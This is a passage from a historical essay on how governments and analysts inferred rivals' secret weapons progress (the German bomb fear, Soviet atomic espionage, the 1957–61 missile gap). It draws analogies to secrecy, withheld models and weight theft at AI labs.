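Flyorov could infer a lot from missing papers because nuclear physicists normally published. Suppose one AI lab in ten has made a major secret advance, and that 90% of those labs go quiet. If only 5% of the other labs go quiet, there is a 67% chance that a silent lab is hiding an advance. If 60% of the others go quiet for ordinary commercial reasons, the chance falls to 14%.

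AI has moved toward the second case. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues still described the field as led by scientists who strongly valued sharing knowledge, though they thought states might want more secrecy as the rewards became clearer. A year later OpenAI kept o1's training methods secret. A lab that stops publishing may have found something extraordinary, or it may simply not want to help its competitors. Its researchers may also be busy with products. It would be more telling if a lab abruptly stopped publishing on one subject but continued on most others, because a general policy of commercial caution wouldn't explain the difference. Even then, its researchers might be withholding an idea they consider dangerous before anyone has made it work, as Breit's committee did.

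Withheld models, such as OpenAI's mathematics model in 2025 and Anthropic's Model 2 in 2026, are the best-documented sign. But outsiders learned something about what each model could do, so these developers were closer to Holmes's missile owner than to a silent rival. They may have withheld the models for ordinary reasons, such as unfinished testing or the cost of running them.

In their statements to Mills, though, the two companies did not say how far ahead their unreleased models were. A customer who applied the unravelling argument would conclude that the lead was small, since a company seeking sales and investment would want to advertise a large one. But a company worried about regulation, theft or a government takeover might keep quiet because its lead was large. A government project does not need to attract customers, so its silence is even weaker evidence that it has no results to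 report.

Restrictions on researchers' travel are hard to interpret for similar reasons. A government might keep its AI experts at home to protect a breakthrough, but it might also fear that foreign companies will hire them or that foreign officials will question them. It could have both fears even if its labs were well behind. An order that covers the whole industry reveals almost nothing about any single lab. A well-known researcher who stops appearing at conferences might have joined a secret project, but might equally have changed jobs, joined a startup that hasn't launched yet, fallen ill or had a baby. It would be harder to find an innocent explanation if a dozen specialists in the same narrow field all stopped appearing within a month.

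Analysts can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose each of the four signs (no papers, no travel, missing staff and withheld models) is three times as common at labs hiding a major advance as at other labs, and the chance that a given lab is hiding one starts at 10%. If the signs are independent, seeing all four raises the chance to 90%. But a single new security policy could produce all four, in which case they are no stronger evidence than one sign and raise the chance to only 25%.

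## The Manhattan Project: a feared German bomb and Soviet spies

The physicists who kept fission research out of American journals in 1940 feared a German bomb. They had to guess how far Germany had got, much as outsiders now guess about a closed AI lab, and they overestimated its progress. Soviet intelligence had agents inside the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, so Moscow had a fairly accurate picture of it. Yet the Soviet government made little use of that knowledge until August 1945.

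### Fear of a German bomb, 1939 to 1941

The chemist Otto Hahn discovered in Berlin in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split. Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes how quickly German scientists saw the military uses. Around the time the French team published its neutron count in April 1939, the Hamburg physicist Paul Harteck told the military authorities that a vastly more powerful explosive was probably possible and that the first country to use it would have an "unsurpassable advantage". A committee called the Uranium Club began coordinating research that month. In September the army took over and released physicists it had drafted so that they could work on fission. Plokhy judges that Germany was soon ahead of everyone else.

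Szilard knew almost none of this when he and Albert Einstein prepared a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939. They wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. They added that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. The evidence was thin, but the suspicion was reasonable, and within weeks the German army had a fission project.

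In May 1940 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Germany had ordered every atomic scientist to drop all other work. In fact, the German research effort was fairly small. A Russian historian at Yale posted the article to his father, Vladimir Vernadsky, an eminent mineralogist in the Soviet Union, who used it to press for a Soviet uranium program. The exaggerated report thus helped start Soviet work. Rumors about American work also reached Germany. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, later recalled hearing at the outbreak of war that the American military was funding atomic research, though Plokhy points out that it had not yet allocated any money for a bomb.

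Fear of Germany did not by itself produce a large American program. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Einstein letter led to a badly run committee with few resources. The United States spent about $15 million in the three years before the program began to grow rapidly in late 1942, and more than 100 times as much in the next three.

A credible estimate of what a bomb would require was still missing. In 1939 a French physicist had calculated that a bomb would take 44 tons of ordinary uranium. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, estimated that it would take only a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most easily. British scientists developed their idea into the MAUD report of July 1941, which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The head of the American committee filed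 his copy without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and the scientists he spoke to then persuaded Washington to act.

### Opposite guesses in 1942

As American scientists grew more confident that they could build a bomb, they became more afraid that Germany was already building one. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) dates the peak of this fear to mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due.

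Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German scientists were as capable and well informed as his own colleagues, and that they had reached the same conclusion about what to do. He also wanted a faster American program and argued for one in his memo.

He was right about what the Germans knew. According to Wellerstein, they had seen the same possibilities at the same time but judged the task harder and riskier. In 1942, just as the United States moved from research to production, Germany decided that a bomb would take an immense effort for which it could hardly spare the resources, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian says that when Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what resources he would need, Heisenberg named a very small sum,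 and Speer concluded that the scientists weren't serious.

Historians disagree about why he asked for so little. One theory is that he knew how small a bomb could be and hid this from the government. Others think he never worked it out properly, perhaps because he was not eager to build one. In 1939 he had calculated that a bomb would take hundreds of tons of nearly pure uranium-235.

Each side judged the other's hidden work by its own plans. The Americans thought a bomb was feasible and feared that Germany was building one, while the Germans thought a bomb was out of reach during the war and assumed that America wasn't building one. Restricted Data, Wellerstein's blog on nuclear secrecy, quotes Heisenberg recalling that when someone asked him about an American bomb, he said it was "extremely unlikely, but not impossible". Secrecy led the Americans to overestimate their rival and the Germans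 to underestimate theirs, because the two sides held different beliefs about the physics and the cost.

Compton had evidence only that Germany might have bombs in 1943, so he exaggerated the threat by saying that it should have them. It was still reasonable in June 1942 to fear a German bomb and prepare for one, and nobody could have shown that Compton was wrong.

### Looking for a project that wasn't there

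In late 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up a group to study German atomic work. The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, a chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany. They could easily account for Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. By the end of the year the British had concluded that the German project was making no real progress toward a bomb.

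Groves agreed in January 1944 that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but he wrote that while definite grounds for doubt remained, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He wanted someone to explain away both the repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material and its scientists' early interest in the problem. The Allies also worried because Germany was accumulating heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen). According to The New York Review of Books, nobody could think of a use for it except to cause a chain reaction in uranium. The Germans did want it for a chain reaction, but in a reactor, and they had no program to turn that reaction into a bomb.

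How much Groves should have trusted the British depends on how likely they were to miss a large program. Suppose an analyst in 1943 saw a 30% chance that Germany had one, and thought British agents would miss it one time in five. Their failure to find anything would lower the chance to about 8%, or to about 2% if they would miss it only one time in 20.

Even a 2% chance of a German bomb could have justified continuing the project. At that probability, the American bomb would be worth its cost purely as insurance if facing Hitler's bomb without one was at least 47 times as bad as paying for a bomb that nobody needed. At 8%, it would have to be only 12 times as bad. Most Allied leaders would surely have put the ratio above 47, so accurate intelligence could hardly have changed the decision. Groves's reasoning was still too strict, because he wanted to remove every doubt before relying on the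 evidence. Wellerstein observes that the possibility of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify almost anything.

In February 1944, a month after Groves had called German use of the weapon unlikely, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". "Probably" was too strong for the evidence the project had by then, although Stimson may not have seen the British assessment, and a country can be in a race it is unlikely to lose. In June he spoke of the race in the past tense and said that Germany had probably been ahead at the beginning.

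Ord finds it surprising that the Allies appear to have spied so little on the German nuclear program before D-Day, given how much depended on knowing its state. They took the program seriously enough to sabotage its heavy water supply repeatedly.

### What Alsos found, and why the project went on

Groves eventually sent the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, to investigate. The team followed the Allied armies across Europe, with the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific leader. In November 1944 it searched the University of Strasbourg for Weizsäcker. He was away in Germany, but The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023) reports that the agents found his papers, calculations and letters, which Groves later praised as unusually complete and dependable evidence.

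Goudsmit's team also inspected laboratories, interviewed scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. He concluded that month that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one within a reasonable time. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the Allies had seized the remaining German materials and scientists in spring 1945. According to Time, Goudsmit later told the Senate that leading German physicists had thought atomic weapons were "a hundred years away" and that the Allies were even further from success than they were.

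| Date | Allied view | German reality | Was the view reasonable then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–41 | Germany may be ahead | Army-run research, perhaps in the lead | Yes |
| June 1942 | Compton: bombs due in 1943 | Deciding against a full weapons program | As a possibility, but not as a forecast |
| January 1944 | Groves: German use unlikely but not ruled out | Small-scale reactor research | Yes |
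| February 1944 | Stimson: probably in a race | Small-scale reactor research | Doubtful |
| November 1944 | Goudsmit: no bomb | Small-scale reactor research | Yes |

The American project continued, partly because the Allies never learned at any single moment that the danger was over. Its purpose had also changed. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the program's emphasis would shift if they were considering using the bomb against Japan. By April 1945, Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, was describing two aims that did not depend on Germany. He promised a weapon that would end the war sooner, and he argued that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons.

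Money was also a factor. Leo Szilard, who by then opposed using the bomb on Japan without warning, recalled the politician James Byrnes arguing that the project had cost $2 billion and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, once it was clear that Germany was not in the race. A worst-case inference about Germany had started the project, but the work continued after that inference was corrected.

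### How the fear affected risk-taking

Fear of finishing second made the Americans willing to waste money. They built plants to separate uranium-235 by several methods and pursued a plutonium bomb at the same time, so that at least one route would work before the war ended. At its peak in 1944, the project took 0.4% of national output and employed about 125,000 people. Both the uranium and plutonium routes produced working bombs, and the United States dropped one of each on Japan, three days apart.

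The project also accepted security risks. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a country racing to build its most important weapon could not be choosy about whom it hired when many of the best physicists sympathized with the Soviet Union. Excluding them would have reduced the risk of spying but slowed the project.

It is harder to show that fear of Germany made the scientists careless about physical dangers. One worry was that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the project's physicists did calculations to check that it wouldn't. A mistake would have been fatal at the first test, which took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. If they took too large a risk that day, it was not to beat Germany. By then the schedule depended on the war with Japan and the project's own momentum.

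### What the spies passed on

German intelligence heard only rumors about the Manhattan Project. Soviet intelligence learned far more, mainly because it could draw on communist sympathizers in Britain and the United States. According to the US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, most of the spies volunteered and acted out of conviction.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, offered to help Soviet intelligence in late 1941 while working on British atomic research. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist there, approached the Soviets that autumn. David Greenglass, an army machinist, was passing on secrets from the same laboratory. None of the three knew what the others were doing.

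| When | Source | What Moscow learned |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 1941 | Probably John Cairncross, a private secretary in the British government | The MAUD committee thought a bomb was feasible |
| March 1943 | Possibly Fuchs | Reactors could run on ordinary uranium and make plutonium for a bomb |
| Spring 1943 | "Perseus", never identified | Summaries of 237 secret papers |
| From late 1944 | Hall | Data on implosion and other parts of the bomb's design |
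| February 1945 | Possibly Donald Maclean, a British diplomat | Britain and America were buying up the world's uranium |
| September–October 1945 | Greenglass and Fuchs | Details of the explosive lenses, then of the whole implosion bomb |

Plutonium mattered because chemists can extract it from used reactor fuel, which is much easier than separating two nearly identical forms of uranium. But a plutonium bomb has to be detonated by implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. This was one of the hardest problems at Los Alamos. Receiving the design from two spies helped persuade the Soviets that it was not American disinformation, and they copied it for their first bomb.

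### A well-informed project that stayed small

The MAUD report reached Moscow in autumn 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and a weapon that was years away could not help. In Holloway's account, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap because his British agents' information seemed too good.

Other reports of British, American and German work followed. The historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history archive, that Moscow informed its New York station that all three countries were rushing to build a bomb. The reports, along with warnings from scientists such as Georgy Flyorov, led Stalin in September 1942 to order a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge. He read the MAUD report that autumn and advised the government that a bomb was much more feasible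 than Soviet scientists had thought. In 1943 he had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

Two letters from autumn 1944 show how little this had changed. On September 29, Kurchatov told Beria in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1944) that other countries had concentrated scientific and engineering power on this problem on an unprecedented scale. He wrote that the situation in the Soviet Union, despite major improvements, "remains completely unsatisfactory", and asked for an effort worthy of a great state.

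Beria sent the security service an instruction about atomic intelligence the same day. Three days later its head, Merkulov (1944), in *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People’s Commissar for State Security)*, assured him that the service was still working to get more detailed information on foreign uranium research and had received important data on the start of American work in 1942 and 1943. He also proposed cutting contacts between American Communist Party leaders and scientists working on uranium, because conditions in the United States had become more difficult for Soviet agents.

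The letter is best known for its claim that Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told the Soviets in 1942 that the work had begun. Historians dispute this claim, and the published text comes from a book rather than an open archive. If the letter is genuine, Beria was asking for more information from abroad on the same day that Kurchatov asked him for more support within the Soviet Union.

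Beria took control of the Soviet atomic project at the end of 1944, and it began to move faster. But Holloway estimates that in early 1945 it still involved 1,000 people at most, about as many as the German project, which had learned nothing from spies. In May 1945, with the war in Europe over, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

### What Hiroshima changed

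After the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, Stalin created a special committee for the Soviet bomb project and a new organization to run its plants. Kurchatov (1946) recorded in *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov* that Stalin met him the following January, promised him all necessary help, and told him to work on "a Russian scale" without trying to save money. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

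Ord argues that one of the most important atomic secrets was that the weapon could work, because governments hesitate to spend enormous sums on something that may be impossible. Hiroshima removed that doubt. Kurchatov had believed in the bomb since 1942, so the proof mattered mainly to the Soviet officials who controlled the budget. Spies had already told them the bomb could work, but they half distrusted those spies, and now the proof was public.

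Hiroshima also showed that the United States would use the bomb, and made the weapon politically important. According to the historian Michael Gordin, Stalin did not believe that nuclear weapons were very significant strategically, but he understood how much the Americans valued them. The end of the war also freed workers and factories, so the bomb was not the only cause of the expansion. But the modest request in May suggests that peace in Europe alone would not have produced a crash program so quickly.

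The Chinese or US government might likewise have reliable reports of a rival lab's unreleased model for months and do little, then react strongly to a public demonstration, even though its experts learn nothing new from it.

### How much time did spying save?

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb project fall between one and three years. OSTI puts the gain at 12 to 18 months or more, while Ord reports common estimates of one to two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway wrote that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, which implies a gain of two to three years. Gordin doubts that the Soviets saved any time, because they had to check everything they received, but agrees that they avoided a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reasonably argues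 in response that checking a design is easier than inventing one.

Richard Rhodes, another historian, estimates two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. That seems high, because Kurchatov's project was tiny for nearly all of those 29 months and could not have used most of the extra time.

The Soviets also needed four years of all-out work even with the American design, while the Americans took about three years without it. The Soviet Union was in ruins, and in August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium. Kurchatov said that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. Some estimates credit the whole spy network with saving about as much time, so the design was probably not the main obstacle. This evidence favors the lower estimates, which hold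 that spying saved one to two years.

### Hidden from Congress, known in Moscow

Soviet intelligence arguably knew more about the Manhattan Project than most of Congress did. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that in 1944 Congress authorized $800 million for the bomb in an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew. That year the Soviet physicist Kurchatov noted that his latest batch of intelligence documents ran to about 3,000 pages.

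*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about stopping spies. Groves worried that Congress might cut off funding or subject him to burdensome investigations after the war. He later testified that his security system was meant mainly to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to root out disloyalty.

But counterintelligence officers did look for Soviet spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) cites an official history's count of about 100 suspected espionage cases. In 1943 and 1944, officers uncovered Soviet contacts at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago and removed several people. A vague budget clause was enough to keep Congress out, but spies were harder to keep out because they were among the scientists and technicians doing the work. OSTI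 thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have prevented Soviet penetration entirely. Secrecy in a national AI project can likewise shut out the legislature that is supposed to oversee it while failing to keep out the foreign government that was the reason for the secrecy.

### Correcting an estimate and copying a method

Hall claimed late in life that he had at first meant only to tell the Soviet Union that the United States was developing atomic weapons. A former Soviet intelligence officer's notes cast doubt on this, since they record Hall saying in 1944 that Moscow should also keep up with the experiments and construction. In any case, he went on to pass technical details. A spy can correct a rival's estimate of a project by revealing only how far it has got, but revealing how it works also helps the rival catch up.

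News of a rival's progress can be hard to separate from technical knowledge. Soviet physicists had concluded that reactors needed enriched uranium, which seemed to put reactors out of reach. In 1943, spies reported that the British and Americans were designing reactors that used ordinary uranium. The Soviets reconsidered their assumption and almost immediately found the right arrangement for themselves.

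Official disclosure carries the same risk. Within a week of Hiroshima the US government published the Smyth Report, which described much of the project but left out key technical details. The first version accidentally included a sentence on reactor poisoning, a build-up of waste products that can shut down a reactor. The government removed it from the second version. Soviet readers later compared the two versions line by line, and the deletion alerted them to the problem.

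If an AI developer published a model's test scores and revealed that the model had needed surprisingly little computing power, competitors would know that a more efficient method existed and was worth looking for. Stealing the model's weights would help a rival even more. The Soviets still needed mines, reactors and hundreds of thousands of workers after stealing a bomb design, while a thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

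Based on the atomic record, Ord guesses that even a lab as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Leads between released AI models have lately lasted about three months. Spying would erase much of such a lead if the ideas leaked after two months, but if they took two years, the information would usually arrive out of date. Leaks might come sooner in peacetime, when companies hire one another's staff, although AI developers face fewer people willing to spy for ideological reasons than the Manhattan Project did.

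Spying also gives each side evidence of the other's bad faith. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist, passed atomic secrets to the Soviets from Canada, and his exposure in 1946 may have made the United States less willing to put nuclear weapons under international control. The Soviets learned from a spy that their wartime allies were trying to corner the uranium supply. Each country then understood the other's capabilities better and had more reason to fear its intentions.

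In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed a way to correct the Soviet estimate without theft. He urged Roosevelt and Churchill to bring the Soviets in as partners before using the bomb, hoping to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill refused. Ord points out that they had little to lose, since the Soviets already had access to the technology, though neither leader knew that. Their ignorance might have made the gesture more convincing, because Stalin would have seen them give up what they believed was a secret. But he might equally have taken it for a threat, and a few words about a new weapon would probably not have held back a government that wanted its own.

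## Threat inflation: the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. For the next four years many Americans wrongly believed in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviets had, or soon would have, far more of these missiles than the United States. American intelligence agencies had once thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by 1961, but in the middle of that year the Soviets had about four.

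### How the estimate rose

In March 1957, in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*, the agencies called their solid information "minimal" and expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. After the August test, the Soviets launched the first two satellites, Sputnik I and II, in October and November. A December briefing paper, CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), moved the estimate up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

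The full estimate that month, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), put the first force at up to 10 prototype missiles. It said the Soviets could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10. The agencies knew of only four launches from the new long-range test site. Two had put the Sputniks into orbit, and one dissenting officer thought the other two had mainly been tests for the satellites. Nobody had direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to mass-produce the missile or had built launch sites for it.

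The agencies admitted that they had "selected arbitrarily" a program of 500 missiles to see whether the Soviet economy could support it. In one version, 50 trains of 110 to 120 cars would each carry ten missiles, at a total cost of about $2.5 billion. The agencies concluded that the Soviet Union could afford this, but they had no evidence that it planned to. In August 1958, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the agencies moved the dates back slightly but kept the numbers, adding in a footnote that these "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

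The journalist Fred Kaplan doubts that the choice of 500 was arbitrary. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, he traces it to an earlier scare about bombers. American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers at a Moscow air show in 1955. Air Force intelligence assumed about twice as many existed, and the next year's estimate projected 500 bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then studied the planes' tail numbers and found that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. When the bombers failed to appear, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500. This seems plausible, since people who need an arbitrary number often choose one they already have in mind.

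In February 1960, the agencies first forecast what the Soviets would probably build, in NIE 11-8-59, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, issued that August, contained three rival forecasts because the agencies disagreed so much. The table also takes some of the August figures from Bird and Bird, and the 1961 figures and the numbers actually deployed from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history.

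| Date of estimate | Agency | Forecast for mid-1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | None |
| August 1958 | Joint estimate | 500 possible in 1961 or 1962 | None |
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA director | Between 50 and 200 | 400 |
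| August 1960 | Air Force | About 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "A few" | 100–200 |
| **Actually deployed** | | **4** | **91** |

The first two rows show missiles with trained crews at finished sites, and the rest show launchers. Sources differ slightly on how many the Soviets had. Parkinson and Potter count four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, while the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts two missiles at the end of 1960. In September 1961, after satellite photographs had covered much more of the country, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

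### The Gaither report

Before the December 1957 estimate, a panel of outside experts, the Security Resources Panel (1957), had recommended a large missile program. The Eisenhower administration had set up the panel, first led by H. Rowan Gaither, as part of a review of civil defense that included fallout shelters. The panel reported on November 7, four days after the second Sputnik, and its recommendations went far beyond shelters. It warned that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960.

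The panel worried most that a surprise attack could destroy Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers on the ground. It wanted SAC to disperse its planes and get them into the air faster. It also wanted to increase the planned initial force of American missiles from 80 to 600 ICBMs and from 60 to 240 shorter-range missiles.

The case for protecting the bombers was stronger than the case for more missiles. The panel's director told Eisenhower privately that, on a recent day, relatively few SAC planes could have taken off within the likely warning time. The Americans could check this weakness themselves, and even a modest Soviet force might exploit it. The panel wanted 600 ICBMs to match an expected Soviet force, but nobody had good evidence of how large that force would be.

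According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Eisenhower told the panel that the country must neither panic nor become complacent. He asked how much of the national income Americans would be willing to spend. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles pointed out that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was stronger than it had ever been in peacetime. Eisenhower also wondered how long the morning's discussion would stay secret, and newspapers were soon writing about the report.

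In *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'* (1959), a CIA analyst accepted that the Soviets would soon have many more missiles but doubted that they could use them to win a war. The Soviets would have to surprise every Strategic Air Command (SAC) base at almost the same moment. SAC could keep between a quarter and a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, and some would get through Soviet air defenses. The analyst thought a Soviet planner would have to expect nuclear retaliation of at least 100 megatons. Many people who warned of the gap were therefore making two worst-case inferences, one about the number of missiles and another about what the Soviets could do with them.

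### What the agencies couldn't see

The Soviet Union kept foreigners out of most of its territory, and for most of the 1950s Western intelligence had no agents with access to the missile program. But an American radar in Turkey tracked test flights, and U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in early 1961 that the agencies had probably detected virtually every successful launch. They knew much less about how many missiles the Soviets were making or where they were putting them. In his draft, which survives in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Kent wrote that on this evidence the agencies "would prefer to pass over it completely" and give no numbers. They did not think they could stay silent, however, because the missile seemed so dangerous.

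Soviet missile tests were the best clue that the forecasts were too high. In November 1958, when the CIA knew of 10 tests, a panel of outside missile experts expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15 more. The panel concluded that the program was proceeding at a deliberate pace, and the agencies soon dropped the idea that it was a crash effort.

American analysts still couldn't find any Soviet missiles outside the test sites. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody had seen signs of work on that scale.

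The more of the country the U-2s had covered, the more the lack of sightings should have lowered the estimate. Suppose the planes had photographed a quarter of the places where launch sites might be. If the Soviets had ten sites under construction, scattered at random, the photographs would have missed all ten about 6% of the time. If there had been only one site, they would have missed it 75% of the time. The lack of sightings was therefore fairly good evidence against a large force, but weak evidence against a small one.

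The Air Force replied that the sites might not be scattered at random and could be in the areas the planes had not reached. This was partly true. The Soviets were building an ICBM base at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, which the U-2s had never photographed. A U-2 was due to fly over the base on May 1, 1960, but the Soviets shot it down on the way, and the flights stopped. The base did hold missiles, but far fewer than the Air Force expected.

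Army intelligence took the lack of sightings more seriously than the other agencies did. In the August 1960 estimate, it objected that dismissing this evidence as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The other agencies had reasoned correctly that failing to find missiles didn't mean there were none, but this didn't justify forecasting 400 of them.

The first Soviet ICBM was huge and difficult to handle, and it could not hold its fuel for long. The CIA later concluded that in 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few and concentrate on better models. The agencies also didn't know about this decision at the time, and because tests showed that the missile worked, American analysts expected the Soviets to build it in large numbers. A rival watching an AI developer could make the same mistake if it saw a powerful experimental model and assumed that the developer would run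 it on a large scale.

### What the Soviets could build and what they would build

The forecasts of 1957 and 1958 described what the Soviets could build, but American officials and politicians compared them with what the United States planned to build, which made the gap look larger. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that the new estimate described what the Soviets probably would do, and that there was no missile gap.

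The change of method helped lower the forecast, as did the slow pace of testing. The new forecast of 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961 was 60% to 72% below the old figure of 500, but it was still 35 to 50 times the number that the Soviets had.

To forecast what the Soviets would do, the agencies had to assume what they wanted. The agencies calculated that Moscow would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging SAC's air bases and unprotected missile sites. They thought this would take a crash program, and they saw no sign of one, so they forecast a smaller force that could still deter the United States or strike first in a crisis. Six months later they repeated the calculation and found that the answer varied too much with their assumptions to be reliable. They didn't seriously consider that Moscow might be willing to wait for a better missile.

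Changing the method also made the lower figure look suspicious. At a Senate hearing on January 29, 1960, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Allen Dulles, the CIA director, repeatedly explained that the agencies also had new evidence, but much of it was too secret to discuss freely. An agency that lowers an inflated estimate may have to persuade people that it isn't hiding a real threat.

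### The Air Force's interest

A large Soviet missile force would help the Air Force argue for more bombers and missiles of its own. The Air Force gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Kaplan reports that George Keegan, an intelligence officer at the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, claimed in briefings that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

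Companies had an interest too. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, told Allen Dulles that Dulles's staff were undercounting Soviet ICBM tests. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary and a leading Democratic critic of Eisenhower, had brought Lanphier to the meeting. Dulles had an Air Force colonel investigate, and the colonel found nothing to support the claim. Lanphier's sources may have been including tests of shorter-range missiles.

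But the Air Force's interest does not explain most of the error. In February 1960 it forecast 185 launchers for mid-1961, well within the range that the other agencies accepted. Even the Army and Navy expected about 140, or 35 times the real number. The big disagreements were about later years, when the Air Force expected the Soviets to keep building until they had "decisive military superiority". By August 1960 it forecast 700 launchers for mid-1963, compared with the CIA director's 400 and the Army and Navy's 200.

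The Army and Navy had better estimates, but the two services' interests also made those estimates easier to dismiss. Kaplan says that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, because both services would gain if the Soviet threat turned out to be small. The Navy's intelligence office had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. By June 1961 the two services' figures were close to the truth, but like the Air Force's, they suited their services' budgets.

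### The 1960 election

John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president in 1960, used the missile gap against the Republicans. In October he said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that Allen Dulles had briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles in July, although people often say that Kennedy didn't know the classified estimates. When Kennedy asked how the United States compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department.

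The briefing might not have changed Kennedy's mind. The official estimate at the time was still that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, and under plans from 1957 the United States would have had only 65 Atlas missiles in 1961. Someone who trusted both figures would reasonably have expected a gap. Kennedy inflated the threat mainly by presenting a disputed forecast as fact and by favoring the Air Force's numbers.

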